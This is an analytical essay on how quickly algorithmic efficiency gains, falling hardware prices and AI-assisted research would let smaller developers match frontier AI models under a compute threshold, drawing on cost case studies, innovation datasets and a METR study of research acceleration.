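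The growth of affordable compute matters more when g is low. If rents stayed flat and h were 1, the group with $1 million would wait 4.8 years instead of 3.7 at g = 3, and 2.3 years instead of 2.0 at g = 10. If H100 rents kept rising by 35 per cent a year and nothing cheaper became available, the wait at g = 3 would be 6.6 years. Rents seem unlikely to rise for that long, since chip makers have a strong reason to expand supply, but a shortage of a year or two would delay small groups by several months.

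### A slower rate for small runs

The table probably understates the wait for the smallest budgets. The earlier evidence implies an efficiency factor of 1.6 to 2.2 for small runs, partly because some improvements save less compute at small scale. At those rates, a group with $1 million would wait 4.7 to 6.6 years to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. A hobbyist with $1,000 would wait 11 to 15 years, compared with less than five years at g = 10.

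However, researchers measured the slower rates in runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, and $1 million buys roughly 50,000 times that much compute. The rate for such a group probably lies between those of hobbyists and frontier developers.

The rate of progress may also change during the wait. Suppose the compute needed falls tenfold a year until it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and only twofold a year after that. The first stage takes a year, by the end of which the group's $1 million buys 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The model then needs about 14 times as much compute as the group can buy, and closing that gap takes another 2.6 years, for a total of 3.6 years instead of the 2.0 in the table. A group with $10 million would wait about 1.3 years instead of 1.1, because it spends much less time in the slow stage. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is invented for this example, and nobody has measured where progress actually slows.

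### Retraining GPT-2

GPT-2 has the best public record of falling training costs. OpenAI's original 2019 run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000, according to a calculation by Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026). By comparison, nanochat's run in January 2026 took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73.

The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which is g × h in the formula. If h was 1.4, g was about 1.8. Someone who had $73 in 2019 had to wait seven years to train a model of this quality. The formula gives 6.2 years for g = 2, 4.4 years for g = 3 and 2.4 years for g = 10, so the rates estimated for frontier models would have given far too short a wait here. This isn't a fully independent test, because Byrnes used the same fall in cost to estimate a rate of 1.7× for small runs.

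In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the lower cost of training GPT-2 to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, and expects the cost to fall further. nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* shows training time falling from 3.04 hours to 2.76 within a week, on the same type and number of chips. Part of the speedup came from doing some of the arithmetic in a shorter number format, which makes each operation faster without reducing the number of operations. This saves money but doesn't help a developer stay under a threshold measured in FLOP.

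Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, a software vendor's blog post, reports a later record of 1.65 hours and $48. If the figures are right, the time fell by 46 per cent from Karpathy's January run, but the cost fell by only 34 per cent because the rental price of the eight chips had risen from $24 an hour to about $29.

### Retraining GPT-3

No one seems to have kept a comparable record for the full GPT-3. Repeating its original training run of 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP would cost about $630,000 at November's rental prices, compared with at least $4.6 million in 2020. The cost therefore fell sevenfold in six and a half years, or by a factor of about 1.36 a year, from cheaper computing alone. This is close to the 1.4 used in the table, though the $630,000 estimate assumes that the hardware runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

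Better methods should have reduced the cost of matching GPT-3 much further, but how much further depends almost entirely on g. After six and a half years of progress, the cost would be about $7,000 at g = 2, $500 at g = 3, and 20 cents at g = 10. Twenty cents would rent one H100 for about four minutes, which isn't believable, so g can't have been 10 for models of this quality throughout the period. The estimates near 10 come from recent models near the frontier, and extending them over many years, or down to very small runs, gives absurd results.

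The closest published figure is Karpathy's May 2024 estimate, reported by Willison (2024), that training the version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters would cost about $2,000. With 300 billion tokens, that run takes about 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule of thumb. At that price, $1 million would buy about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024. That makes the figure of 5 × 10²³ for late 2026 look reasonable for a simple model, but it is weak evidence of the cost of matching the full GPT-3, which has 500 times as many parameters.

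### Arcee's Trinity Large

Arcee, an American startup with about 30 employees, offers a more demanding test. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight model it had trained from scratch. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says that the model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, and that Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took 6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.7 × 10¹³), or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

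Arcee AI says it spent $20 million in total on four models over six months, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations (Interconnects, *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*). VentureBeat describes the $20 million as the cost of the training run for Trinity Large alone, but the company's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that an unfinished version of Trinity Large scored about 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-R1, released a year earlier, scored 71.5 per cent. Arcee did slightly better on this test with about a third of R1's estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which fits an efficiency factor of 3 or a little more over that year.

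Comparing Trinity Large with OpenAI's o1 suggests faster progress. If we treat R1 as o1's equal, Arcee matched o1 16 months after its September 2024 release with about a thirtieth of the compute, which means the compute required fell by a factor of about 13 a year. But the estimate of o1's compute is speculative, and R1 came close to o1 only on some benchmarks. Both comparisons rely on one score that Arcee reported itself, and leave out the compute Arcee used after pre-training. They are consistent with any rate from the older estimate of 3× a year to the faster recent estimates.

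The formula did much worse at predicting how much compute Arcee could afford. At November's rental prices, the whole $20 million would have bought 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak. That is more than R1 took, so the predicted wait to match R1 would have been zero. Arcee's final run used 7.5 times less compute than the predicted 10²⁵ FLOP.

One reason is that the chips did far less useful work than assumed. Arcee used 2,048 B300s, and Atkins told VentureBeat that pre-training took 33 days, so the run used about 1.6 million chip-hours. Each chip performed about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If a B300 is twice as fast as an H100, this is about 11 per cent of its peak speed.

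New hardware partly explains the low utilisation. Sirovatka and colleagues report intermittent chip faults and early software that didn't fully support the B300. Atkins said the data centre also took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. But Trinity Mini, a smaller model that Arcee trained on older H200 chips, seems to have run at only about 9 per cent of peak. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so their chips spend more time moving data. These models need less compute for a given quality, but the lower utilisation means their cost falls by less than their compute.

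If small developers of such models typically get low utilisation, the table understates the wait. At 10 per cent of peak instead of 40, a dollar buys a quarter as much compute, and the wait grows by about a year at g = 3 and six months at g = 10.

Repeating the run by renting the same number of B300-hours would cost about $17.6 million at November's price, nearly as much as the whole project cost. Atkins estimated that training on older Hopper chips, such as the H100, would have taken two to three months. Renting 2,048 H100s for that long would cost about $9 million to $13 million at November's prices.

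### Costs beyond the final run

Epoch AI found that AI developers spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. If an outsider could put only about a tenth of its research computing budget into final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would wait another 1.6 years at g = 3, or about ten months at g = 10.

Arcee ran as few experiments as it could by relying on other developers' results. Atkins said the team spent about two months choosing a design from published research, favouring methods another laboratory had already used. It chose an optimiser called Muon partly because the Chinese company Moonshot had trained a Kimi model with it. Arcee also left out some methods that might have saved compute, such as training in a shorter number format, because it was already trying so many new things.

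A small group would still need to run some experiments. Arcee trained two smaller models, including Trinity Mini, partly to find problems before the large run. Training those two models took up to about 920,000 H200 chip-hours in total. Even then, some problems can appear only at full scale. Karpathy warns that settings tuned on small models don't carry over reliably to larger ones, and Atkins made a similar point about Arcee's data.

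Atkins said the first ten days of training Trinity Large were unstable, and that parts of the network began to collapse after about a trillion tokens. The team changed how the network shares work among its parts, and the final run then finished without any sudden jumps in its error. Arcee wrote that it didn't have "infinite retries". Ten days on that cluster would cost about $5 million at November's price, which is half the total budget of a group with $10 million.

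Training also continues after the main run. Arcee used about 230 billion tokens of examples to turn the base model into an assistant, which took little compute. Reinforcement learning took more. It used about half of Arcee's cluster, and at the time of the interview Atkins wanted another month of it. If that month also used half the cluster, it would take about 740,000 chip-hours, nearly half as many as pre-training.

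Arcee got its training data from a partner, DatologyAI, which generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by rephrasing good web pages. Neither company has published what this cost. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview, suggested that another group could download the best open dataset instead, though he thought the result would be somewhat worse.

Arcee had 13 people working on the models every day. If each earned between $100,000 and $350,000 a year, the range for junior researchers at DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, six months of their salaries would cost roughly $0.7 million to $2.3 million. This is a modest part of $20 million, but a group with $1 million in total couldn't both pay such a team and train a competitive model, so it would need volunteers or a much smaller staff.

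Arcee's overall spending gives a rough way to include all these costs. The company spent $20 million and used 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its final run, or about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP per million dollars. At that rate, a project with a total budget of $10 million would wait 3.5 years at g = 3 to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1.9 years at g = 10, compared with 2.1 and 1.1 years in the table. A project with $100 million would wait 1.9 or 1.0 years, though large projects may do better because they can spread the cost of staff and data over more compute.

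These estimates also assume that the group has its team, data and software ready when it can first afford the run. Arcee had years of experience adapting other companies' models, but it still needed six months to get from its first small model to Trinity Large. Its chief executive, Mark McQuade, said it also stopped looking for customers and committed 65 to 70 per cent of its capital.

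## Would excluding outsiders slow the efficiency gains themselves?

The waiting times in the previous section assume that outsiders' methods keep improving at the past rate. A compute barrier might lower that rate, because researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models. If outsiders made half as much progress each year on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold annual efficiency gain would fall to about 3.2-fold, and a hundredfold gap would take four years to close instead of two.

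The evidence suggests that a limit on compute would slow outsiders' research but not stop it, and that secrecy would slow it further. AI systems that help with research can speed it up, but so far the clearest gains have come from models that their developer hasn't released.

### What 36 past innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips where he could.

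The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could repeat them in about 28 hours, for about $80 at November's rental price.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation. Most of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

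Among the other innovations, the compute used in development grew about 2.5× a year, and hardware speed grew about 2.1×. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap at GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

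Losing half the innovations would still halve the logarithmic rate of progress if all of them were equally valuable, doubling the wait for a given efficiency gain. Barnett thinks the count overstates the effect, because researchers under a cap would design experiments that need less compute or run their chips for longer. Eight H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 10²³ FLOP, roughly what the Chinchilla experiments took.

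### Newer innovations took more compute

Barnett's list of innovations makes it possible to separate the newest from the rest. The rental costs below use November's H100 price and the same 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Cap on development compute | Rental cost | Innovations under the cap, of all 36 | Innovations under the cap, of the 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | $200 | 14 | 0 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | $2,000 | 18 | 0 |
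| 10²² FLOP | $20,000 | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | $200,000 | 29 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2 million | 36 | 8 |

A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would allow half of all the innovations but none of those from 2024, so a similar cap today would probably block more than half. The list can't show whether the same is true of a limit on chips, because it has no hardware figures for the eight innovations from 2024.

Barnett estimates that the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s if the trends continue. The American rule on remote access allows only about 750 H100s without a licence. MAGIC's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be less of an obstacle because it applies to each training run, so researchers could spread 10²⁴ FLOP over dozens of experiments without breaking it. Barnett has a stricter kind of cap in mind, such as a monthly budget of 10²¹ FLOP for everything a developer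 does.

DeepSeek developed five of the eight innovations from 2024, despite having much less compute than the leading American developers. This supports Barnett's view of export controls, though he warns that developers tend to cite their own work, which probably inflates the Chinese share.

### Ideas that prove themselves only at scale

Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Weighting them by their effect would make a cap at GPT-2's compute look weaker in one respect. Of the two innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable, the Transformer would have fit easily under the cap, while Chinchilla scaling, which took about 10²³ FLOP, would have exceeded it. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer contributed about three times as much as Chinchilla scaling.

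However, after a method is invented, someone has to test whether it still helps in a large training run. Barnett's totals often leave out this testing because they cover only the paper that introduced the method. Some methods look harmful at first. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, multi-query and sparse attention both made the smallest model less efficient, so a researcher who could train only models of that size would have had good reason to drop them.

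This affects large outsiders more than small ones. A hobbyist doesn't need a method that helps only above 10²⁵ FLOP, but a company training just below a legal cap might need methods that work at its own scale. If the cap covers all the compute the company uses for research, it can't run many tests at that size.

### How much experiments limit progress

Developers spend far more compute on research than these published totals suggest. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of the research compute budget.

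Barnett's figures leave out failed and preliminary experiments. If each innovation took ten times the published compute in total, a cap of 10²¹ FLOP would allow only those with a published figure below 10²⁰, which is 14 of the 36 instead of 18. That would weaken his conclusion but not overturn it. His conclusion would be weaker still if the unreported compute were concentrated in the most valuable innovations, but nobody has published the data to check.

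It is also unclear how much of this spending is necessary. A laboratory with plenty of chips can test many ideas at once instead of thinking harder about which to test. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models software progress as depending on two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments. If labour can largely replace experiments, a group short of chips can make up for the shortage with more or better researchers. Otherwise, extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips.

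Researchers don't know which is closer to the truth. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a 2025 argument by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

### A project that stops publishing

Secrecy could hurt outsiders more than a shortage of chips would. Companies developed 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list. If an exclusive project absorbed the leading companies and published nothing, outsiders would lose access to many future innovations of this kind. Universities developed the other seven, and six of those took less than 10²¹ FLOP, so academic research could continue under quite a strict compute cap.

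The measured rates of progress already reflect some secrecy. Barnett's list contains only published methods, because he had no access to closed laboratories' unpublished ones. Meta and DeepSeek built strong models without those unpublished methods, although DeepSeek may have benefited from them indirectly by training on other models' outputs. Complete secrecy would therefore slow progress further by less than the leaders' full contribution to research.

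Anthropic recently gave a reason for secrecy that would also apply to an exclusive project. It let METR study how fast its models were improving, then removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said the information was commercially sensitive, so safety wasn't the only motive.

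Keeping methods secret also creates a growing stock of ideas that could leak. Suppose the project's efficiency improves 10× a year while outsiders manage 3×. After two years, outsiders would need about 11 times as much compute as the project to get the same result. A single leak could eliminate much of that difference, so the compute outsiders need would fall suddenly instead of gradually. A government watching only the outsiders' published progress would have no warning of the drop.

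### Legal limits on efficiency research

A government could also restrict the research itself. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) describes a regime that bans training above a compute threshold and restricts research that would undermine the threshold. The restrictions would cover work that makes AI more capable in general and work on distributed training, which spreads one training run across many separate clusters. Ideally, they would not affect research on narrow, safer uses of AI.

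Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. How urgently they would need them depends on how far the cap is below the compute required for a dangerous capability. At an efficiency factor of 10, outsiders would close a threefold gap in less than six months and a hundredfold gap in two years. A government that sets its cap just below the danger level would therefore need to restrict research almost immediately.

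Enforcement would be hard because useful research can take so little compute. Half of the innovations in the 2025 study took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which now costs about $2,000 to rent. Inspectors looking for large clusters would miss experiments of that size. The paper suggests tracking researchers instead and regularly interviewing them about their work. Researchers could avoid this by moving to a country that refuses to cooperate.

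Checking other governments would be harder still. States that won't let inspectors into military data centres may also refuse access to classified research programmes. Even a state with no secret programme would need a way to convince its rivals that it had none.

Barnett sees one advantage for enforcement, which is that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if a state recruited many of them into a secret programme. This advantage is smaller against outsiders who only need to improve methods that use little compute, since the list of innovations shows that university researchers have also improved such methods. It would also shrink if AI systems could do the research themselves.

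Governments also have a reason to combine research restrictions with compute limits. If they only banned new research, developers could still get more out of existing scale-dependent methods by buying more chips. Barnett's evidence suggests that compute limits alone would not be enough either, because so many useful ideas took little compute.

### AI systems that speed up research

Using AI to develop better AI pushes in the opposite direction. METR studied this at Anthropic for about eleven weeks and published its report on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

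Anthropic's own figures had been rising in the months before. In its August risk report, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5× in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7× in a later estimate for Haiku 5.5. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that METR's central estimate of 1.9× is higher because it includes newer internal models.

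Anthropic has been more cautious about what these figures mean. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that, in a stock-market filing shortly before METR's report, the company said it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI, but had not identified any current model that had passed it. The company also admitted that it hadn't always recognised acceleration promptly. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

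Other evidence from inside the company is weaker. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers little weight. People responded quickly, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

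Turning a faster rise in benchmark scores into an efficiency factor takes further assumptions. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, the yearly rise in capability is proportional to the logarithm of the product of yearly compute growth and the efficiency factor. If compute grows fivefold a year and the factor starts at their estimate of 6, the product is 30. If capability then rises 1.3 times as fast with the same compute growth, the product becomes 30^1.3, or about 83, and the factor becomes about 17. If capability rises 1.9 times as fast, the factor becomes about 130.

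The higher figure is too unreliable to use in the waiting-time formula. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thought progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But the calculation still shows that even a modest acceleration in capabilities could imply a large rise in the efficiency factor if compute growth hasn't changed.

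### Doubts about the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post on an OpenAI employee's blog, Hyperdimensional, some critics still point to spending on compute, which they say is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. Both claims could be true if the extra money pays for experiments or for running AI assistants. In that case, outsiders under a compute limit couldn't easily copy the speedup. The redactions prevent anyone outside from settling this.

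Other sceptics doubt that the acceleration will sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They infer that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

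Naam also argued that overall progress had not yet shown signs of speeding up. METR's later data, which include unreleased models, are evidence against that claim but don't contradict his estimate of the loop's strength. METR didn't foresee a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, over the next 12 months. It had changed its mind about this several times during the study and wasn't confident in the conclusion.

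A compute barrier could weaken without a self-sustaining loop. If AI assistance doubled the logarithmic rate at which outsiders' methods improve, it would halve their wait and cancel out the loss of half their innovations in the earlier example.

### Progress on a fixed amount of compute

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how fast research could go if AI did it and the supply of chips stayed fixed. A software intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, and the improved systems then do even better research, without needing more hardware. In many models, whether this happens depends on a ratio:

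r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest case, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Methods that work better at larger scale can make r look too high. After discovering such a method, developers have usually applied it in larger and larger runs, which increases its measured benefit. With a fixed supply of chips, that extra benefit wouldn't appear.

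Davidson shows how to correct for this with invented numbers:

1. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵.
2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The usual calculation therefore gives a gain of about 3.3×.
3. To remove the effect of scale, the company applies the 2026 methods to a run of only 10²⁵ FLOP.
4. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the corrected gain is 2.5×.

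The correction is modest because the company's training runs grew only threefold between measurements. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, so he thinks scale-dependence does little to prevent a software intelligence explosion. He doesn't know how the companies make their calculations, and asks them to publish the data.

An outsider under a fixed cap is in a similar position to the company in this example because its training runs can't grow either, so the corrected figure is better for estimating how long the cap will last. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5× is about three quarters of 3.3×, so the outsider would wait about a third longer than the usual figure suggests. This applies to outsiders whose training runs are nearly as large as the leader's. For a small group with a millionth of the compute, Davidson's correction is far too small, and the slower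 rates measured in small runs are a better guide.

### Who would get the faster research

Outsiders can't use most of the models behind Anthropic's acceleration. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. TheZvi suggests that Anthropic may have held back Model 2 out of concern that it would accelerate others, though Anthropic may just have built it for specialised internal work.

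Today, outsiders can get similar help from open-weight models after a delay of some months. Under an exclusive project, they would have only the old open models as research assistants, while the project would have better models and far more chips to run them on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power in one country or company for similar reasons (*Three types of intelligence explosion*).

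The project's efficiency factor could then rise while the outsiders' factor stayed flat or fell. That would help a government keep a capability from outsiders as long as nothing leaked. But a leak would do far more damage, because a stolen model could give outsiders its ability to do research as well as its existing skills.

*The Closing Window* points out that a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If that model could automate AI research, its new owner could use it to find more efficient methods without doing a large training run first. A threshold that counts only training compute wouldn't detect this.

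A small group would still have trouble matching the project's pace, because it could run only a few copies of the model at a time, and those copies would use chips needed for the experiments they proposed. More chips wouldn't remove every limit. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers may make limited progress if they can't divide up their work and combine the results.

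## Does a moving frontier keep outsiders behind?

A leader with far more chips also benefits from better methods, so outsiders can improve quickly for years without catching up. The lead can last as long as the leader keeps training better models and extra compute keeps making them more useful. But outsiders still eventually reach each capability the leader has reached, so a lasting lead doesn't stop a dangerous capability from spreading.

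### Two effects of one shift

Pilz and colleagues treat AI development as two conversions. Money buys computation, and computation produces performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h gives the number of operations that a sum of money buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations yield. Both improve over time, so any given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and any given investment yields more performance (the performance effect).

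The paper's example has three actors: a large investor who tries to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little money. Each actor's spending stays constant from year to year, all three get new methods at the same time, and none can use another's model. The paper gives no figures, so suppose the three can buy 10²⁶, 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP, hardware prices stay flat, and the efficiency factor is 10. Suppose also that a dangerous capability X takes 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods.

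| Years from now | FLOP needed for X | Who can train a model with X | What the leader's run would take with today's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | Nobody | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 10²⁶ | The leader | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 3 | 10²⁴ | The leader and the company | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 5 | 10²² | All three | 10³¹ FLOP |

When the company reaches X, the leader can already train a much stronger model, perhaps with a more dangerous capability Y. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its spread the critical period. In this example, it lasts two years for the company and four for the individual. With an efficiency factor of 3, both periods would roughly double.

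### Why a tenfold gap stays tenfold

If better methods make every operation three times as productive, the leader and the outsider both gain a factor of three, so a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

Whether a constant ratio means a constant lead depends on how we measure the lead. On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold compute advantage is always worth about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

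The leader's advantage, measured in time, shrinks when progress speeds up. Suppose both budgets stay constant and computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year. An outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute is then about 19 months behind if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and about ten months behind if it increases tenfold each year.

### Leaders have been spending more

In practice, the gap between leaders and outsiders has grown because the leaders keep raising their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4× to 6×). Training costs have grown 3.5× a year.

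As hardware gets cheaper, the compute an outsider can buy on a constant budget grows only about 1.4× a year, so it falls further behind the leader even if it uses the same methods. Its lag grows by about six months a year if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and by about four months a year if efficiency improves 10×.

Growth this fast probably can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The top developers can outgrow the market only while other users have a large share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on total chip production.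 If the leader's training compute then grew 2.5× a year, the outsider's lag would grow by only two to three and a half months a year. Money seems less likely to be the immediate limit, judging by Anthropic's recent expansion, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined.

### GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

The growth has also been uneven. Each earlier GPT model took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about a fifteenth of that. GPT-5 very likely took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

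Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to new post-training methods for reasoning, which can replace roughly nine tenths of pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance after cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training spending unchanged. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments and suitable data, and it faced pressure from competitors to release something soon.

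Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The 5× growth rate describes the largest training runs, and some of those, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't produce the best models. An outsider may therefore need less compute to match a leader than the leader's largest training run suggests. If a capability takes 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, an outsider with a fixed budget reaches it one to two years sooner.

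Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further gains would then require larger runs again.

### How much private methods add

Leaders can also extend their lead by keeping their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much this matters, using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression attributes differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own methods, and features of the individual model.

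By one estimate, compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period studied. Some developers had much better methods than others, but they were not necessarily the ones with the most compute. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. The estimate for OpenAI is about ten times, but it is so imprecise that OpenAI may have had no advantage.

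Mertens and colleagues may overstate the importance of compute at the frontier. They use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, the top model in their study. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knew of. If GPT-4.5 took as much compute as Grok 4 and the rest of the regression stayed the same, compute would explain about 90 per cent of the improvement since Llama 2, the top model at the start of the period, instead of more than 100 per cent. The study also excludes reasoning models, and adding the ten in its data made frontier progress look less dependent on scale.

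Private methods matter more to a developer trying to reach an old capability with little compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15 per cent fell 50-fold. Shared progress and private methods contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so an outsider limited to the shared methods would have seen its compute requirement fall only about 7.5-fold. The private methods may include distillation, and the compute figures leave out the teacher model.

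### The argument that small models will catch up

A lead also shrinks when there is little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute can barely improve them. Once the leader nears a performance ceiling like this, the access effect continues to help everyone else catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that steeply diminishing returns could have a similar result even without a ceiling.

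Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen to language models in general. They start with a formula for the lowest loss a developer can reach with C operations of training compute:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute shrinks the first term, but no model can get below 1.7. They then compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000, with a leader who starts from the same budget and increases it about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and algorithms that improve 2.8×. Putting these numbers into the formula, with 10²⁰ FLOP for the first $1,000, gives the following gaps:

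| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70× | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000× | 0.09 |
| 20 | about 10¹¹× | 0.01 |

The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

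The evidence doesn't settle whether this is happening. Gundlach and colleagues found that models cheap enough to run at a fixed price were quickly approaching the best ones. But many of these cheaper models come from developers with large training budgets, and an exclusive project wouldn't sell access to its models. For training compute, they had to use the number of parameters as a rough proxy, and on that measure the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing. Their theory predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027, so a growing gap in 2025 doesn't refute it.

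### Small differences in loss can matter a lot

Models can converge in loss without converging in what they can do, and benchmarks with a maximum score can hide the difference. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that near the frontier, each tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro. But gains on any such test have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, whether or not the models' abilities are still growing.

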